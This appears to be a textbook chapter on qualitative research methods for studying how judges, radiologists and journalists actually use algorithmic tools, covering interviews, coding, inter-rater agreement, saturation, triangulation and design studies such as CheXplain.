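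Pruss's interviews with judges were semi-structured, so she had a list of topics but could follow up on whatever a judge brought up. Half of them lasted 50 minutes or more. In her published interview guide, she repeatedly asks for particular cases: one from the past week, one in which the tool changed the sentence, and one in which it had no effect. This is good practice because it is harder for a judge to make up a case in which a message on a form changed the sentence than to claim to consider all the available information.

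Pruss gives distrust of algorithms a smaller role partly because judges tended to bring it up late in the interview. But the order of questions in the published interview guide partly determined that timing, since questions about risk tools in general were in the sixth of seven parts. Judges could have mentioned distrust earlier, because the third part covered their first impressions of the tool and any concerns about its introduction.

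### From a note to a theme

Coding means attaching short labels to passages in notes or transcripts so that researchers can find and compare similar ones. Lebovitz and colleagues began with open coding, in which researchers make up the labels as they read instead of starting from a fixed list. They published examples of their notes and codes but didn't say which note received which code, so the match between note and code in this example is a reconstruction.

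| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Raw note | Dr. K looks at an area the AI has marked on a mammogram. It looks to her just like normal tissue elsewhere in the image. "I have no idea what it's thinking," she says. |
| Code | "Questioning what the AI is looking at" |
| Related code | "Guessing factors behind AI output", which would fit a paediatric radiologist who wondered how much weight the software gave to different bones |
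| Theme | Opacity: radiologists cannot see why the AI produced a particular result |

A theme is a broader idea that connects several codes. Radiologists in all three departments were frustrated by unexplained results, so this theme could not explain why the departments behaved differently. Other codes captured the difference, such as "updating original diagnosis", which chest radiologists often did, and "quickly disregarding AI results", the usual response in the breast department. To find out why, the researchers mapped each kind of diagnosis step by step, compared the steps across departments, and arrived at the idea of AI interrogation practices. Building an explanation from the data in this way, often while still collecting more, is called grounded theory.

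Researchers can give one passage several codes. A Pennsylvania judge said of the tool's message, "I have no idea where it is on the form," and could not recall looking at it. In Pruss's published list, the first remark fits a code about not knowing where the information appeared, under the theme of familiarity and misconceptions. The second fits a code about paying no attention to the tool, under the theme of use. Recording both lets researchers consider whether one caused the other.

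Two people may code the same passage differently. Teams can measure how well they agree with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, used kappa when choosing which papers to include. Four people screened titles and abstracts and discussed their disagreements until kappa was above 0.8. This screening removed 84 per cent of the papers, and people who each rejected 84 per cent at random would agree about 73 per cent of the time. If the papers the screeners practised on were typical, a kappa of 0.8 required them to agree on about 95 per cent of those papers. Pruss coded her interviews alone, so she had no second coder to compare with. She reviewed the recordings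 and transcripts several times and looked for evidence against her themes.

### Saturation and triangulation

Researchers reach saturation when further interviews produce nothing new. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, Pruss was already hearing the same answer about the tool by her third interview. Stopping there would have been risky, because if one judge in ten used the tool, three judges picked at random would include no user 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), compared with 21 per cent for fifteen judges (0.9¹⁵). Pruss continued in three smaller counties, where she expected judges' politics and habits to make more difference, and got the same result.

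A study can reach saturation, the point at which new data add no new answers, on one question but not on another. Pruss reached it quickly on whether judges used the tool, but their reasons for ignoring it continued to vary. The evidence that judges ignored the tool is therefore stronger than the evidence that her list of reasons is complete.

Triangulation means checking a finding against a different kind of source. Pruss checked what judges told her against interviews with probation officers and Commission staff, public testimony, and recordings of the Commission's meetings. Her best check was the Commission's own analysis, which found no change in how often judges ordered reports. The Commission had spent years building the tool and Pruss opposes such tools, so a shared bias is unlikely to explain why their findings agree.

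She also used member checks, in which researchers take their findings or interpretations back to participants for correction. These can catch a misunderstood remark, but they are less useful for testing an explanation, because a judge who doesn't know why he overlooks a line on a form can't confirm anyone else's explanation.

At Urbanside, the three tools looked similar in vendor documents and published tests. This helped the researchers rule out the explanation that departments differed simply because chest radiologists had the only tool with a good record.

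### What observation and interviews each miss

Every radiologist at Urbanside clicked to display the AI's results. A log of those clicks would have shown complete adoption, and a survey asking radiologists whether they used the AI might have too. The researchers watched what radiologists did after clicking, so they could see that the results rarely changed anything in two of the departments. A leader of AI research at the hospital told them that explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well, and they might have believed this if they had interviewed only people in such positions.

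Interviews also depend on how well people know themselves. Nine of Pruss's 15 judges remarked, without being asked, that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven said their own sentencing was better than that of other judges.

An observer in a Pennsylvania courtroom might have seen a judge holding the sentencing form, but she could not have told whether the judge had skipped the risk tool's message, read it and disagreed, or never known it was there. Pruss could distinguish these possibilities by asking.

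Courts are also harder to observe than reading rooms for other reasons. A pretrial hearing may last five minutes, and the judge may have read the file alone beforehand. Judges don't usually think aloud for trainees the way Urbanside's radiologists did, so a visitor hears only the reasons they choose to give in public. Some judges are also reluctant to talk, and several of those Pruss interviewed were ashamed to be on record as knowing so little about the tool.

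People may also behave differently because they are being watched. A chest radiologist might look more carefully at the areas the AI circled if a researcher is beside her. Ten months of visits reduce this problem, since it is hard to keep behaving differently for that long with a full list of patients, but a researcher who visits a court for a day can't rely on this.

### Comparing newsrooms with criminal courts

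Ethnographers can also compare settings directly. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Angèle Christin, then an assistant professor of communication at Stanford, compared web journalists, who have software that measures how many people read each article, with legal professionals, who have risk scores. She chose the two fields because they differ markedly, and was surprised by how similarly people in them used algorithms.

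In both, Christin found a gap, which she calls decoupling, between what the algorithms were supposed to do and what people did with them. Managers might present a tool as central to the work while the people meant to use it carried on much as before. She describes three ways journalists and legal professionals limited the influence of algorithms. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form of resistance | In a newsroom | In a court |
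|---|---|---|
| Foot-dragging | An editor never opens the page of traffic figures | A judge leaves the score sheet unread |
| Gaming | A reporter writes a misleading headline to get more clicks | An officer picks the answers that will produce the score he wants |
| Open critique | A reporter argues that clicks don't measure quality | A prosecutor argues that the score ignores the facts of the case |

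Comparing judges with journalists supports a more general conclusion than studying courts alone would. If only judges had resisted, the cause might have been something specific to judges, such as their independent status. But journalists, who have no such status, reacted in much the same way. Lebovitz and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for differences between departments of the same hospital.

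"Technology changes things, but perhaps not always as much as we think," Christin told Stanford News in *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Pennsylvania is an extreme example, but not for the reasons her work would suggest. She and Sarah Brayne, who studied police in Los Angeles, found that resistance was strongest where managers could also use an algorithm to monitor staff. Pruss saw no such monitoring in Pennsylvania. A score can go unread because staff are protesting surveillance or because a form is badly designed, and someone watching from the public benches couldn't tell which.

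Brayne and Christin also suggest that algorithms move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than removing it, and this idea did hold up in Pennsylvania. Pruss had not set out to test it, but judges told her that probation officers have enormous freedom in preparing presentence reports. In one county, the reports even recommend a sentence.

### The portability trap

A tool that works in one workplace may not work in another, even if people in both resist algorithms in similar ways. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the mistake of assuming otherwise the portability trap. Programmers learn to write code that others can reuse, which is usually a virtue, but a tool made for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another.

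One example is COMPAS, which its developer designed for decisions about treatment and supervision. Suppose the software wrongly rates a man as high-risk. He attends some unnecessary classes if officials use the score to assign places on a drug programme, but he may spend extra years in prison if a judge uses it to set his sentence. The formula and its error rate are the same in both cases, so no test of accuracy would reveal the difference. The trap therefore covers more than technical problems, such as a chest X-ray model performing worse in Hanoi because the patients there differ from those in its training data.

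Selbst and colleagues describe five traps, including the portability trap and the framing trap. The framing trap is to draw the boundary of the system too narrowly and leave out the people who act on its output. Pennsylvania's outside reviewers made this mistake. According to Pruss, they consulted none of the people affected by the tool and assumed that judges would order a report whenever the tool recommended one, so they projected that reports would become more consistent across counties.

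Designers of transparency tools can also fall into the portability trap of assuming that a tool will transfer to a new setting. For example, they might assume that a list of factors will help judges because a box on an X-ray helped physicians. Some tools may transfer, but someone has to study the tool again in the new setting to find out, or design it there from the start.

### Designing CheXplain with physicians

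In *CheXplain* (2020), Xie, Chen and colleagues worked with physicians in three stages to design a tool to help them explore and understand an AI's analysis of chest X-rays.

The researchers began by surveying radiologists and referring physicians, the doctors who send patients for X-rays and receive the radiologists' reports. They asked whether physicians need explanations, and if so, when and what kind. Including both groups was sensible, because a referring physician trying to understand a radiologist's report is in a similar position to someone trying to understand an AI's.

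The researchers then worked with three physicians on a low-fidelity prototype, a rough mock-up that is easy to change, and settled on eight main features. Finally, they built a high-fidelity prototype, which looks and behaves much more like finished software, and six other physicians evaluated each feature. Using new physicians mattered because the first three would have been judging their own ideas.

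Six people are enough to find common problems. If a feature confuses 30 per cent of physicians, the chance that at least one of six will find it confusing is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. If it confuses only 5 per cent, the chance is 26 per cent. The study was not designed to show whether a tool makes diagnoses more accurate, and six people would be far too few for that. It was valuable mainly because physicians influenced the features before anyone had invested in finished software.

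### What 82 evaluations measured

Most research on explanations in medicine takes place after design but before everyday use, when researchers ask clinicians to try a prototype. For their 2025 review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and narrowed 13,860 records to 82 user studies in healthcare. They excluded studies in which people simulated the AI, so an experiment like ChestAId would not have qualified.

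Of the 82 studies, 41 were purely quantitative, 31 combined quantitative and qualitative methods, and 10 were purely qualitative. Interviews were by far the most common qualitative method. A few studies used observation or ethnography.

| What researchers assessed | Studies out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | About 30 |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 22 |
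| Mental effort | 20 |
| Speed | 12 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Reliance | 2 |

The figure for reliance is low partly because the reviewers define reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine. They put studies of whether people changed their answers or agreed with the AI in a separate category, called explanation power. Ten studies measured one of these two things, and including them brings the total to 12, still only about one study in seven. Even these studies may not distinguish people who follow good advice from people who follow bad advice.

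Researchers studied users' understanding most often, but they mostly measured it by asking people whether they understood. This is a serious weakness because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Only two studies used questionnaires to find out how users thought the model worked. Researchers also usually measured trust with tick-box questions. Most teams wrote their own questions and almost none reused another team's, so trust scores from different studies are hard to compare.

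Only seven studies examined whether an explanation suited the setting where people would use it, and just one examined specifically how it would fit into their work. Most studies tested a prototype only once. The reviewers give this as one reason the studies neglected reliance, which develops with repeated use. A single test would not have revealed that Urbanside's breast radiologists had learned over several years to dismiss the AI's marks.

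These studies have one clear advantage over most experiments on recidivism. In 75 of the 82, the participants had formal medical training, so they were much closer to the real users than crowd workers are to judges. The reviewers would like their framework tested in other fields, including education, industry and human resources. Courts would be a harder test, since the person affected by the decision often wants an explanation too, and only three of the healthcare studies examined how people with a medical condition responded to explanations.

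### Small samples, single sites and researchers' opinions

Small samples are a problem for experiments as well as for fieldwork. Of the 41 quantitative studies in the review, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. If half of 16 clinicians prefer a heatmap, the true share could be from about 25 to 75 per cent. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend that researchers who can recruit only a few people do a thorough qualitative study instead. That is good advice if the question is how or why people use a tool, because a few careful interviews can reveal a reason that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire.

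Pruss's sample of 15 judges is too small to show how common it was for judges to use the tool. Two of the 15 regularly looked at the tool's message. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, the share among all judges could be as low as 2 per cent or as high as 40. Her claim that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool therefore depends heavily on the Commission's data.

Lebovitz and colleagues face a similar limit because they studied only one hospital. They can't show how often radiologists elsewhere use unexplained results, and their guess about poorer hospitals is still untested.

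Pruss states that she regularly contributes to campaigns against the use of such technology in the justice system, and she concludes that risk tools should be abolished. She also explains that taking part in rallies helped her win the trust of her consultants, and that being a white academic from a respected local university helped her gain access to judges. Readers who know her views can see where to be careful, although disclosing them does not remove their influence. Independent evidence supports her finding that judges ignored the tool, but her choice of which explanations to emphasise depends more on her judgement. A researcher who favoured risk tools might have given more weight to the judges who wanted a better one.

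### Combining fieldwork with trials

Fieldwork can keep researchers from running an expensive trial of a message that few people read. Suppose Pennsylvania had tested its message by showing it in a random half of cases, and the message made judges who read it 10 percentage points more likely to order a report. If only 2 judges in 15 read it, the average effect would be 1.3 points. The number of cases needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so the trial would need about 56 times as many cases as it would if every judge read the message. A few interviews beforehand would have shown that Pennsylvania first needed to make judges notice the message.

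Fieldwork during a trial can help explain the result. If Urbanside added heatmaps to a random half of its bone age results, the records would show whether radiologists changed more of their estimates when they had a heatmap. Observers could sit in on some cases and measure the behaviors coded in the earlier study, such as "pausing to consider AI results". If the heatmaps made no difference, the observers' notes would show whether radiologists had ignored them or studied them and disagreed.

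Observers would see which cases had heatmaps, and their expectations could affect how they code their notes, so a second person should code some of the notes with any mention of heatmaps removed. Researchers can't watch a judge weigh a score in court, but they could interview her later the same day about two specific defendants, only one of whose scores she had seen.
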